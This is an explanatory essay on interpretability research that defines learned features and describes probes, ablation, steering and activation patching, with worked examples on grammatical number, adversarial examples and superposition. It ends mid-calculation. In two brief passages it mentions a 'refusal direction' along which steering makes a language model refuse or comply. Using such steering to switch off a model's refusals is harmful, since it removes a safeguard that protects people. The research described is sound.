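# What a learned feature is: features, emergence and causal explanation in deep learning

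## Networks, activations and the tools for reading and changing them

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Deep learning builds such functions from many successive stages and uses an automatic procedure to set the numbers from examples. These systems recognise photographs, translate text and write software, and in most cases nobody can tell from the numbers how they do it. Researchers who try to find out usually describe a trained network by the "features" it has learned, such as a curve at a certain place in an image or the plural number of a noun. They do not agree on what the word "feature" means, or on how to show that a network has a given feature. Following this disagreement requires knowing a little about how networks work and about four kinds of experiment.

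### From text to vectors

A network consists of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next layer. The smallest working part, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the total, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A neuron that receives the list $x$ has the activation $a = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is the constant and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Without $\sigma$, any stack of layers could be replaced by a single layer of weighted sums.

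An activation vector is the list of numbers a layer produces for a particular input. If the list has 2,048 entries, every vector the layer could produce is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, called the layer's activation space. The activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The network makes a prediction, and a formula called the loss measures how bad the prediction was. Calculus then gives, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. The training procedure, gradient descent, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Engineers choose the data, the loss and the layout of the network, but they do not write rules about plural nouns. If the trained network follows such a rule, someone has to discover it.

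A language model is a network that receives a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, so that "The keys to the cabinet" becomes five vectors standing side by side. Every layer then adds something to each of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step taken by layer $\ell$ as

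$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors that reach the layer and $h'_\ell$ for the same vectors once the attention term has joined them. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The attention term comes from several attention heads, which carry information between positions: at "cabinet", a head gives a weight to each position up to that point and copies in a transformed version of what it finds at the heavily weighted ones. The MLP term (for "multi-layer perceptron") comes from the neurons, which work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

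Grammatical number is a convenient way to test what happens between a model's input and its output. English speakers continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The nearest noun is "cabinet" both times, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get one of the two wrong. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tested pythia-1b, an openly released transformer with 16 layers, on such pairs. The fully trained model preferred the right verb in both sentences for 94.8% of them. This result describes only the model's output, and leaves open whether some state inside the model represents the subject as plural.

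### Reading a state: the probe

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activation vectors. For the question about plurals, the researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the model, records the activation vector at one layer and one position for each, and labels every vector "singular" or "plural". Training on these labeled vectors produces a rule for guessing the label of a new vector. The researcher then scores the rule by how often it guesses correctly on sentences not used in training.

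The usual probe is linear. It computes $w \cdot h + b$ for a vector $h$ and predicts "plural" if the result is positive. Its weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, and a vector's position along that direction is a single number. For example, in a two-dimensional activation space, the vector $(2, 1)$ has position $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$ along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The probe works if plural subjects mostly give positive positions and singular subjects negative ones.

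A probe tests whether this state alone is enough to tell that the subject is plural. Even for that question, a high score needs a check, because a flexible enough classifier can pick up accidental patterns. Barez and colleagues recommend a control that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, which is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. A low score is ambiguous too, since the information may be present in a form that the probe is too simple to extract.

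The larger limitation of probing is that it never intervenes on the model, so it can find information in a state that no later layer uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order, then trained probes to read off the nesting depth (the number of brackets still open). On the harder versions of the task, the probe's estimates correlated with the true depth at 0.67. Yet removing the directions that the probe had found did not reduce the model's accuracy on distant bracket pairs at all. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced that accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a randomly chosen link.

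Further interventions, on the numbers the attention head uses to work out where to attend, indicated that the depth and distance directions do take part in that calculation, so the depth information may not have been idle. The removal shows only that the model could manage without these directions in the residual stream. The probe alone could not have shown this.

### Changing a state: ablation, steering and interchange

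The remaining tools are interventions, in which a researcher changes an internal state and lets the rest of the computation run. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a tiny network that evaluates a true-or-false formula. When the input is (0, 1), its two hidden units take the values −0.34 and 0.94, and its output is −1.2, which counts as "false" because it is below zero. If the first hidden unit is set to 1.34 and the input is left unchanged, the output becomes 0.48, which counts as "true". This shows that the output depends on the first hidden unit, but not what that unit represents.

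Ablation tests whether a model's behaviour depends on a state by deleting that state and comparing the output with the normal output. Deletion can mean setting a neuron to zero, or setting it to its average over many sentences, as Yao and colleagues do. Their sentences come in singular and plural pairs, so the average no longer distinguishes the two. One can also delete a single direction and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. In the toy example, this means subtracting $2 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ from $(2, 1)$, which leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, a vector whose position along the direction is zero.

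One of the neater early results from ablation concerns number agreement. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) reports that in a recurrent language model, an older design than the transformer, deleting unit 776 significantly harmed agreement only when the subject was plural, and deleting unit 988 only when it was singular. A null result is much harder to interpret. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) applied ablation to a transformer language model and found that no single group of components mattered much for agreement, although the model must get the subject's number from somewhere. The paper's explanation is that several parts of the network may compute the number, so that when one is deleted the others suffice.

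Deletion also says little about what a state means. A model that has lost track of number should guess, and be right about half the time, but so should a model that someone has damaged in a cruder way. A more telling test is to reverse the state and see whether the model makes the specific mistake that the reversal predicts. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, did this with BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for subject number, kept its direction, deleted that direction from the data, trained another probe on what was left, and so on until they had up to eight directions. Then they changed each activation vector according to

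$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_j \lambda_j b_j,$$

where $b_j$ are the directions and $\lambda_j$ the vector's positions along them. With $\alpha = 1$ this is ablation. With $\alpha = 2$ it moves the vector to its mirror image on the other side, and with larger values further still. BERT chose the right verb 91.7% of the time beforehand. After the strongest version of the change ($\alpha = 5$, all eight directions, every position in layer 8) it chose the wrong one 84.6% of the time, far beyond what a loss of information would produce. The same change did no measurable harm to predictions for words that carry no number, while an equally large change along eight random directions multiplied perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts, by about 53.

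Steering moves activations a fixed amount along a direction: $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. With $\alpha = 3$, the toy vector $(2, 1)$ becomes $(3.8, 3.4)$ and its position along the direction rises from 2 to 5. The researcher chooses an input, a direction and a strength, then observes whether the output changes as if more of the supposed content were present. The direction may come from a probe, or from subtracting the average vector for one kind of input from the average for another.

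In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found a direction for grammatical number in Gemma 2B, a Google model. It was the direction along which one attention head's outputs varied most when the model read English sentences, with singular and plural subjects at opposite ends. When they added a multiple of this direction to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, the model's preference flipped, on average, to the plural verb, and subtracting it on sentences with plural subjects flipped the preference to the singular. The model's other leading predictions stayed mostly the same. In the newer Gemma 2 2B, the same procedure reversed the preference in one of the two cases and only weakened it in the other. This is fairly good evidence that the direction represents grammatical number and not, say, some peculiarity of English word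 endings, though it covers one family of models and two closely related languages.

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests whether a particular internal state carries the difference between two inputs through to the output. The researcher runs the model on a "source" input and records one internal state, then runs it on a "base" input and replaces the corresponding state with the recorded one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a formal theory of when a small algorithm correctly describes a network, uses these terms. *pyvene* (2024), which documents a software library for such experiments, gives the example of "The capital of Spain is" as the base and "The capital of Italy is" as the source. One advantage of the method is that the model itself produced the inserted value, whereas steering may create a vector unlike any that a real sentence would produce.

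Yao and colleagues put a number on the effect. Their agreement gap, $G$, is the average difference between the log probabilities of "is" and "are", so it is positive when the model favours "is". Suppose that $G$ is 3 for "The key to the cabinet" and −3 for "The keys to the cabinet". Taking the singular sentence as the base, they swap in the plural state of some group of components $C$ and compute

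$$\mathrm{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^{\text{base}} - G^{\text{swapped}}}{G^{\text{base}} - G^{\text{source}}}.$$

If the swap takes the gap from 3 to 0, the score is 50%. If it takes the gap to −3, the score is 100%, and changing $C$ has had as much effect as changing the noun itself. A second score measures how much of the gap disappears under ablation. On these measures, 18 of about 131,000 neurons and one of 128 attention heads capture what Yao and colleagues call the primary channel for agreement in the trained pythia-1b.

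So a reasonable answer to the running question is that these models have states that register the plural, and that their choice of verb depends on those states. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), an overview of this literature, concludes that interventions "go a long way" towards showing that such models represent syntax, but still calls the evidence preliminary. Published claims are often less cautious. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the experiments behind them, and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the experiments support. For instance, papers described probing results with verbs that suggest the model uses the information the probe reads. The comparison was a pilot and depended on how one interprets words like "encodes", so the exact fraction deserves little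 weight.

### Mechanistic interpretability and the need for a unit

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that uses these tools to work out how networks produce their outputs. Barez and colleagues count work as part of the field only if it examines the inside of the model and supports causal claims by intervening. A probe alone does not qualify because it does not intervene, but it can suggest where to intervene.

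Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a computer program from its compiled form, which no longer contains the programmer's variable names. The weights correspond to the program's instructions and the activations to the contents of memory. An instruction such as "add 5 to $x$ and store the result in $y$" is meaningless without knowing what $x$ and $y$ are, so the reverse engineer first has to divide the memory into variables and work out what each one holds. Someone studying a network has to do the same with activation vectors. People in the field hope to use the word "features" for the pieces into which the vector divides, if it divides at all.

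Claims about mechanisms depend on a notion of feature. Someone who says that one attention head passes the subject's number to the verb assumes that "the subject's number" is a separate item in the network, as it is in a grammar book. It would be convenient if these items were single neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Researchers now often search for these items with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a long learned list. Whether the directions they find are features depends on whether a feature is a property of the input, a state of the network, a unit that the network's own computation singles out, or something a researcher finds useful to track.

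A second question is where features come from. Nobody built a plural signal into pythia-1b, and no single weight amounts to one, but the trained model has one. People say that such features "emerge", and they use the same word for abilities that appear only in larger models. The word may not mean the same thing in both cases, and it is not obvious what it adds to "appeared during training".

The last question is how much of a network's behaviour a causal explanation must cover, and how many rival explanations it must exclude, to be adequate. Interventions support the explanation that one model picks a verb using eighteen neurons and an attention head. But a different set of components might pass the same tests, and the explanation might fail on untested sentences.

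## What researchers mean by a feature

A claim that pythia-1b has a feature for plural subjects could be about English sentences, the model's activation vectors, or the procedure the model uses to pick a verb. Five definitions cover most current usage, and each works poorly in at least one case.

### Five definitions

The broadest definition comes from research on image classifiers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as a "function mapping from the input space" to the real numbers. Furriness is a feature in this sense, provided that some rule gives every photograph a furriness score. For a task with two classes, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and the scores average zero, a feature $f$ is useful if it correlates with the label:

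$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives an adversary who may change each image $x$ by a small amount $\delta$ and who always picks the change that hurts this feature most:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes open to the adversary. A feature that meets the first condition and fails the second is non-robust.

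Under this definition, a function that returns +1 for sentences with plural subjects and −1 for the rest is a feature even if no model computes it. The definition also allows some odd cases, such as the sum of furriness and the strength of a faint pixel pattern unrelated to the label. This sum still correlates with the label, and an adversary can reverse the correlation by changing the pattern, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although only the furriness helps predict the label. Gabriel Goh raised this case in a reply to the paper. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions permit it, but argue that their experiments rule it out as an explanation of their results.

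In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) rejected defining a feature as "any function of the input", because cat and car seem to be features while cat + car seems to be a mixture of two. They instead used a working definition of a feature as a property of the input that "a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing". Their example is curves, since curve-detecting neurons appear in one vision network after another above a certain size. The definition is harder to apply to properties that have no neuron of their own, which by their account are much more common. In pythia-1b, for example, the main channel for subject-verb agreement runs through eighteen neurons. One larger model with a single neuron for plural subjects would confirm that "plural subject" is a feature, but no number of models without one would refute it, because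 a still larger model might have it. Elhage and colleagues call their definition slightly circular and warn against settling on any definition too early.

Later surveys place features inside the network. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a "geometric structure" in activation space, such as a direction, whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the presence of a concept, meaning a unit of information that recurs across contexts. A probe tests whether the structure predicts the concept, and an intervention tests whether it is causally relevant. They give the example of a direction researchers have found in language models, along which steering makes a model refuse requests or comply with them. That direction meets the definition, but other structures in other layers might too, so "the" refusal feature may be only one of many.

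Joshi and colleagues avoid this problem with a weaker definition. They call any subspace of a representation (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) a feature, and leave it to experiments to determine whether the subspace means anything. This definition is consistent, but it also counts a randomly chosen direction as a feature, which is not what people usually mean when they say they have found one.

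Many people in mechanistic interpretability would give a fourth definition, that features are the computational primitives of the network's algorithm, the counterpart of the variables in Olah's compiled program. But a network may not run any single clean algorithm, and its primitives are hard to establish even when it does. One well-studied toy network adds whole numbers the way a clock adds hours. Researchers first showed, by trying every possible input, that one of its layers multiplies certain sines and cosines, but they didn't know how it does this. A later proposal was that the layer approximates $(x+y)^2/4$ and $(x-y)^2/4$ and subtracts the second from the first to get $xy$. A further analysis found that it approximates a trigonometric integral. The three accounts match on the layer's output but differ on its primitives, even though the network is small enough to test on every input.

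Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, make the idea of a primitive more exact. They define a feature as a node in a causal graph, meaning a variable in a small algorithm together with its links to the variables that determine it and those it affects. The node's input side is the rule that gives its value for each input, and its output side is its effect on the result. For grammatical number, the input side is whether the subject is plural and the output side is the choice between "is" and "are". States of the network are only candidates for the node's role. A candidate is faithful if it plays that role in how the network actually produces its output.

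Their own thought experiment shows how hard that is to check. It starts with a language model that handles agreement correctly and adds to one layer a neuron that takes the value −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron connects to nothing later in the model, so the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose (the numbers here are only illustrative) that the same layer has a direction for grammatical number, with position −0.5 for singular subjects and +0.5 for plural ones, and that the model writes "are" when this position is positive. If we list the gender neuron first and the number direction second, "The man next to the counter" gives the state (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −0.5).

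Now a researcher treats the diagonal between these two axes as one feature, and runs an interchange intervention that gives the first sentence the second sentence's position along the diagonal. This adds (1, 1) to the state, which becomes (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". The experiment seems to reveal a feature that makes verbs plural after feminine subjects. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It has an input side and an output side, but under normal conditions nothing in the model connects them. The diagonal does not meet the definition of a feature, since the model does not use it as a variable, but it still passes the usual test for one.

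### Vehicle and content

Part of this confusion comes from terminology. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for interpretability researchers, Williams (2024) uses a distinction from philosophy of mind between a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, and its content, which is what that state represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In an image classifier, a direction in activation space might be the vehicle and "dog's head" the content.

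Williams shows that influential papers use "feature" for both, sometimes a few sentences apart. The 2020 paper that introduced circuits in vision networks describes early layers as containing "features like edge or curve detectors", which are vehicles, and elsewhere mentions neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are contents. Elhage and colleagues mostly mean contents, then write of curve detectors that they "are a feature". (Theorists of training have yet another use, in which "feature learning" means a change in the network's kernel, a measure of how alike it treats two inputs.)

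Distinguishing a feature's content (what it represents) from its vehicle (the neurons or directions that represent it) resolves several apparent disagreements. Features can be linear in the sense that their vehicles are directions, even though "contains a dog" is a highly nonlinear function of pixels. Elhage and colleagues note that only the step from features to activation vectors is linear. The distinction also explains how superposition is possible, since a network can represent more contents than it has neurons by using overlapping directions as vehicles. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the two senses raise separate research questions. Whether a language model represents facts about its user is a question about content, and whether single neurons or directions carry those facts is a question about vehicles.

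Sorted this way, the five definitions look as follows.

| Definition of a feature | Vehicle or content | Must the network use it? | Must people understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function from inputs to numbers | Content, even if nothing represents it | No | No |
| Property that gets its own neuron in a large enough network | Content, picked out by the vehicle it would have | Some larger network must represent it | No |
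| Structure in activation space tied to a concept | Vehicle, named after its content | Yes | Unclear |
| Computational primitive | Vehicle, picked out by its role | Yes | No |
| Node in a causal graph | Content on the input side, effect on the output side | Yes, if the candidate is faithful | No |

The third column marks a disagreement that better terminology won't resolve. According to a reader's comment under Williams's essay, some researchers find features by the local statistics of activations, and others by their effect on the whole computation. Sparse autoencoders fall into the first group because they are usually trained without using the model's output. The two approaches can give different answers. In Sharma and colleagues' bracket-matching transformers, a probe could read nesting depth from certain directions, but the model didn't need those directions. Two people can agree about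 the vehicle (these directions) and its apparent content (depth) and still disagree about whether it is a feature. Some philosophical theories hold that a state's content depends partly on how the system uses the state, so the dispute may return as a disagreement about content.

### Two features, four or twenty

Researchers who agree that a feature is something inside the network that the network uses can still have another disagreement. Suppose a network classifies twenty pictures of four kinds of object: red eggs, red cubes, blue eggs and blue cubes. At one layer the activation vector is approximately a pair of numbers $(c, s)$, where $c$ is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and $s$ is +1 for an egg and −1 for a cube. The next layer scores each kind of object by multiplying its colour value by $c$ and its shape value by $s$, then adding the two. A red egg gives the activation (1, 1), so "red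 egg" scores 2, "red cube" and "blue egg" score 0, and "blue cube" scores −2. Other details of the pictures, such as a furry surface, shift the activations slightly.

The number of features in the layer depends on how we describe it. The obvious description has two, colour and shape. We can equally use four, one for each kind of object. The "red egg" feature has the direction (1, 1) and the activation $\max(0, c + s - 1)$, which is 1 for red eggs and 0 for everything else, and the other three work the same way. We can also use twenty, each of which responds to a single picture and has that picture's exact activation vector as its direction. This last description is only a lookup table, but it is the only one of the three that reproduces the layer perfectly, including its response to furry surfaces.

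Elhage and colleagues retell a similar puzzle from neuroscience. Neurons could represent sixteen stimuli, each combining one of four shapes with one of four colours, in three ways. There could be one neuron for each stimulus, eight neurons for the four shapes and four colours, or four on-off neurons that number the stimuli in binary. These three codes look different in recordings. The layer with the eggs and cubes, however, has one set of activations that fits all three descriptions of it, so further recording will not distinguish between them.

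Setting the state to (1, 0), which is red with no shape, can distinguish the two descriptions. If the network works with colour and shape, "red egg" and "red cube" should tie at 1, ahead of the two blue objects at −1. On the four-feature description, the red egg's activation is $\max(0, 1 + 0 - 1) = 0$ and the other three are also zero, so all four scores should be equal. The network described above would give the first result, and a network whose next layer began by computing the four object activations would give the second. Researchers could also withhold red cubes during training and test whether the network names them correctly when they first appear, as it might if it handles colour separately from shape. Or they could look for other parts of the network that use only colour.

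These experiments favour two features for this network, but they rely on states and combinations that the twenty pictures never produce. The four-way description is enough for someone who only needs to know how the network treats the four kinds of object, just as a software tester can divide the possible inputs into classes and try one from each. Sometimes even the lookup table is the right account, as when a language model has memorised celebrities' birth dates and there is no shorter rule to find.

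Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct accurately while using few directions at a time, so they favour some descriptions over others. The colour and shape description needs two active directions for every picture. The object description and the lookup table each need only one, and the lookup table is also the most accurate. An autoencoder with more latents might therefore move from two features to four and then to twenty, while the network stays the same. Researchers do see latents divide into narrower ones as autoencoders grow, and call this feature splitting. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control, not by whether it matches a unique true one. The example supports their view for descriptions that serve different purposes, but it also shows that a description can be wrong for a given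 purpose, such as predicting the network's response to a red object of no particular shape.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The last column of the table covers whether people must be able to understand a feature. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that have no natural human description, yet they introduce "feature" as a term for representations of human-interpretable concepts. Elhage and colleagues reject the requirement. They argue that if the neural network AlphaFold had discovered some unfamiliar chemical structure that helps it predict how proteins fold, the structure would surely be a feature even if nobody understood it at first.

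A real case comes from Ilyas and colleagues' work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. For example, a network may label an altered photograph of a panda "gibbon". Many researchers thought adversarial examples were flukes of training. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each photograph in a training set, changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned the photograph to that class, and relabelled it to match. A photograph that still plainly showed a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these seemingly mislabelled photographs and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

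On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network got 63.3% right, against 95.3% for a network trained on the original photographs and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger collection, the two networks got 87.9% and 96.6%. The wrong labels in this version were random, so the network could have learned from any slight shift in visible properties towards the new label. Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for only a small amount of accuracy. A stricter version rules it out by giving every class a fixed wrong label, so that all dogs are labelled "cat". A network that learned from visible properties would then get every ordinary dog wrong. A new network trained on this version still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

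Ordinary photographs contain patterns that people overlook but that predict the class well, and a standard classifier learns to use them. If only patterns that people can understand count as features, a description of the classifier's features will leave out much of what it relies on. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such models cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. That seems right for these classifiers, and it is a good reason to treat intelligibility as something that some features have and others lack. One could still use the word in the narrower sense, but would then need another word for the remaining patterns.

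Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, questions whether the invisible patterns belong to the world. He objects that the debate has only allowed for signal and noise, and proposes artefacts as a third possibility. Artefacts are useful for prediction, unlike noise, but the processing helps to produce them. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light was, but there was no flare in the scene. Buckner also describes getting a migraine aura whenever he cycled through one particular forest in Germany on a sunny day. The aura was a perfect sign of the forest but not a property of it. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found could likewise be a joint product of the images and the way deep networks process them.

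However, Buckner does not think these patterns can simply be dismissed. Birds with a fourth type of colour receptor see real contrasts in plumage that most people cannot. Human judgements of similarity come from evolution, and Buckner sees no reason to assume that evolution equipped people to pick out every useful regularity in protein folding or quantum physics. What counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose, since a film director may want lens flare. He proposes finding out what causes such patterns, checking whether quite different methods also find them, and asking whether intervening on them gives control over anything in the world. The last test suits protein science better than photographs. A chemist who could produce a chosen fold by manipulating an inscrutable pattern in the chain would have good evidence that the pattern is real, whereas editing the pixels in a photograph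 of a dog does not change the dog.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) in effect ran the second check in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. Using the same procedure as Ilyas and colleagues, they built image sets that kept only the robust or only the non-robust features of a standard collection. They trained networks on these sets with labels and with three methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then measured how well a linear probe could classify images from what each network had learned, as a fraction of the score the same method reached on the full images. On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust set scored 0.645 with labels, but 0.074 with matching copies and 0.141 with removing noise. The robust set scored 0.880, 0.775 and 0.861 respectively. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts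 specific to one way of training.

This supports Buckner's suspicion, though not decisively. The image sets came from classifiers trained with labels, so they contain the patterns those classifiers use. The other methods may rely on different invisible patterns. Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on the robust set by the other methods had hardly any resistance to adversarial changes, which makes it doubtful that the procedure separates robust from non-robust features as cleanly as its name suggests.

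A recent proposal is that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. If a network stores features as overlapping directions, a small change to the input can activate many of them slightly, and the overlaps add up to a wrong answer. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, compared ordinary classifiers with ones trained to resist attack and found about twice as much overlap on average in the ordinary ones. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts on a toy model with enough room to store every feature separately. On this account, the vulnerability comes from how the network arranges its features, while Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to what the features represent.

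The two accounts may fit together. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that training against attacks makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves it fewer features to store and so less need to overlap them. In the paper's test on synthetic data with a known list of robust and non-robust features, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. There is no such list for photographs. Non-robust features also do not explain every attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit them from attacks that exploit a weakness in one particular network's weights.

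## Features as directions in activation space

Elhage and colleagues' working definition, under which a feature gets its own neuron in a large enough network, resembles the "neuron doctrine" for perception that the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed in 1972. Barlow argued that each high-level sensory cell corresponds to a pattern of events about as complex as what a single word names, and that a perception consists of activity in a small selection of these cells. If he was right, a scientist could find out what a brain represents by recording one cell at a time.

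Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner reported in 1986 that a cell in the arm area of a monkey's motor cortex responds to a wide range of reaching directions, so the activity of one cell isn't enough to tell where the arm is going. They gave each cell a vector pointing in its preferred direction, scaled it by the change in the cell's activity, and added up all the vectors. The sum pointed in the direction of the reach. Neuroscientists call this population coding, because the information is in the pattern of activity across many cells.

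Interpretability researchers went through a similar change. The 2020 paper on circuits in vision networks mostly studies single neurons, but it also describes one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and the label "cat" would cover only part of what it responds to.

Sometimes a neuron looks polysemantic only because the researcher is using the wrong axes, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The layer in the earlier example represents colour with $c$ (+1 for red, −1 for blue) and shape with $s$ (+1 for an egg, −1 for a cube). If the network writes colour along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and shape along (−0.8, 0.6), a red egg gives the activation vector (−0.2, 1.4), a red cube (1.4, 0.2), a blue egg (−1.4, −0.2) and a blue cube (0.2, −1.4). The first neuron responds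 strongly to red cubes, weakly to blue cubes and negatively to eggs, which matches no simple property. Yet the position along (0.6, 0.8) is 1 for both red objects and −1 for both blue ones, so the layer still represents colour separately, in a direction that doesn't line up with any single neuron.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than the transformer. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that in a recurrent language model's word vectors, the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between "man" and "woman". Adding roughly the same vector to either masculine word therefore gives its feminine counterpart. Such patterns do not hold consistently. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in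 one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

Elhage and colleagues popularised the name "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022, for the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the term that year and 447 in 2025. The name covers at least three claims, and a feature can satisfy one without satisfying the others:

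- **Reading.** A linear probe can recover the feature.
- **Steering.** Adding a fixed vector changes the feature as intended.
- **Addition.** Features combine by summing, so that the activation vector is $h = b + \sum_i x_i W_i$, where $b$ is a fixed offset, $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ says how strongly it is active.

The experiments on BERT and Gemma 2B support the first two claims for grammatical number, but neither shows that the whole activation vector is a sum of such features.

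The vector for reading a feature (the probe) can point in a different direction from the vector for steering it. Suppose that both are (0.6, 0.8) for some feature, and that an engineer multiplies the second neuron's output by ten and divides all the weights applied to it by ten. The network computes exactly what it did before, but the steering vector must now be (0.6, 8) to have the same effect, and the probe must be (0.6, 0.08) to give the same reading. These two vectors are about 78 degrees apart.

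Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the general rule for how steering vectors and probes transform under a change of coordinates. If an invertible matrix $A$ turns every activation vector $h$ into $Ah$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, while a probe $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$. Converting one into the other requires choosing how to measure lengths and angles. They also find different objects treated as one in the work on the refusal direction. Its discoverers added a vector at its full length in one experiment, and in another removed the activations' component along that vector's line, which doesn't depend on the vector's length. Both interventions worked, and the discoverers concluded that there is a single refusal direction.

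Park, Choe and Veitch proposed the causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that unifies reading and steering. Lee and colleagues describe the work as starting from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", and asking whether the differences share a subspace, whether a linear probe can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector can change it. Under the causal inner product, these three properties become one. In LLaMA 2 7B, Park, Choe and Veitch found linear representations for gender, for English to French and for country to capital, but not for the relation of part to whole. The theory applies only to the model's last layer, where a simple formula turns the activation vector into next-token probabilities, so it does not justify claims about earlier layers. It also requires word pairs, and a feature that represents the Golden Gate Bridge has no obvious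 counterpart word.

Olah also distinguished two claims about features in a 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The 2022 definition, which he helped to write, had combined the claim that each feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Linear behaviour here means that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes only its intensity. Olah considers this claim much more important, because most interpretability work can continue with small changes if some features have several dimensions. If features do not add and scale, even how to interpret a network's weights becomes an open question again.

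There are also theoretical reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that networks mostly apply weighted sums, which handle directions with little distortion. Transformers also repeatedly rescale their activation vectors, which changes the vectors' lengths but preserves their directions. These arguments suggest that directions are convenient for a network, but training may not always find the convenient solution.

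### Superposition

The addition claim leads to a problem of space. A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles. Suppose it has to store five features, and gives them five unit vectors $w_1, \dots, w_5$ spread evenly around the plane, 72 degrees apart. To read feature $k$, the network takes the position of the activation vector along $w_k$. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, then $h = w_1$ and the five readings are

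$$1, \quad 0.309, \quad -0.809, \quad -0.809, \quad 0.309.$$

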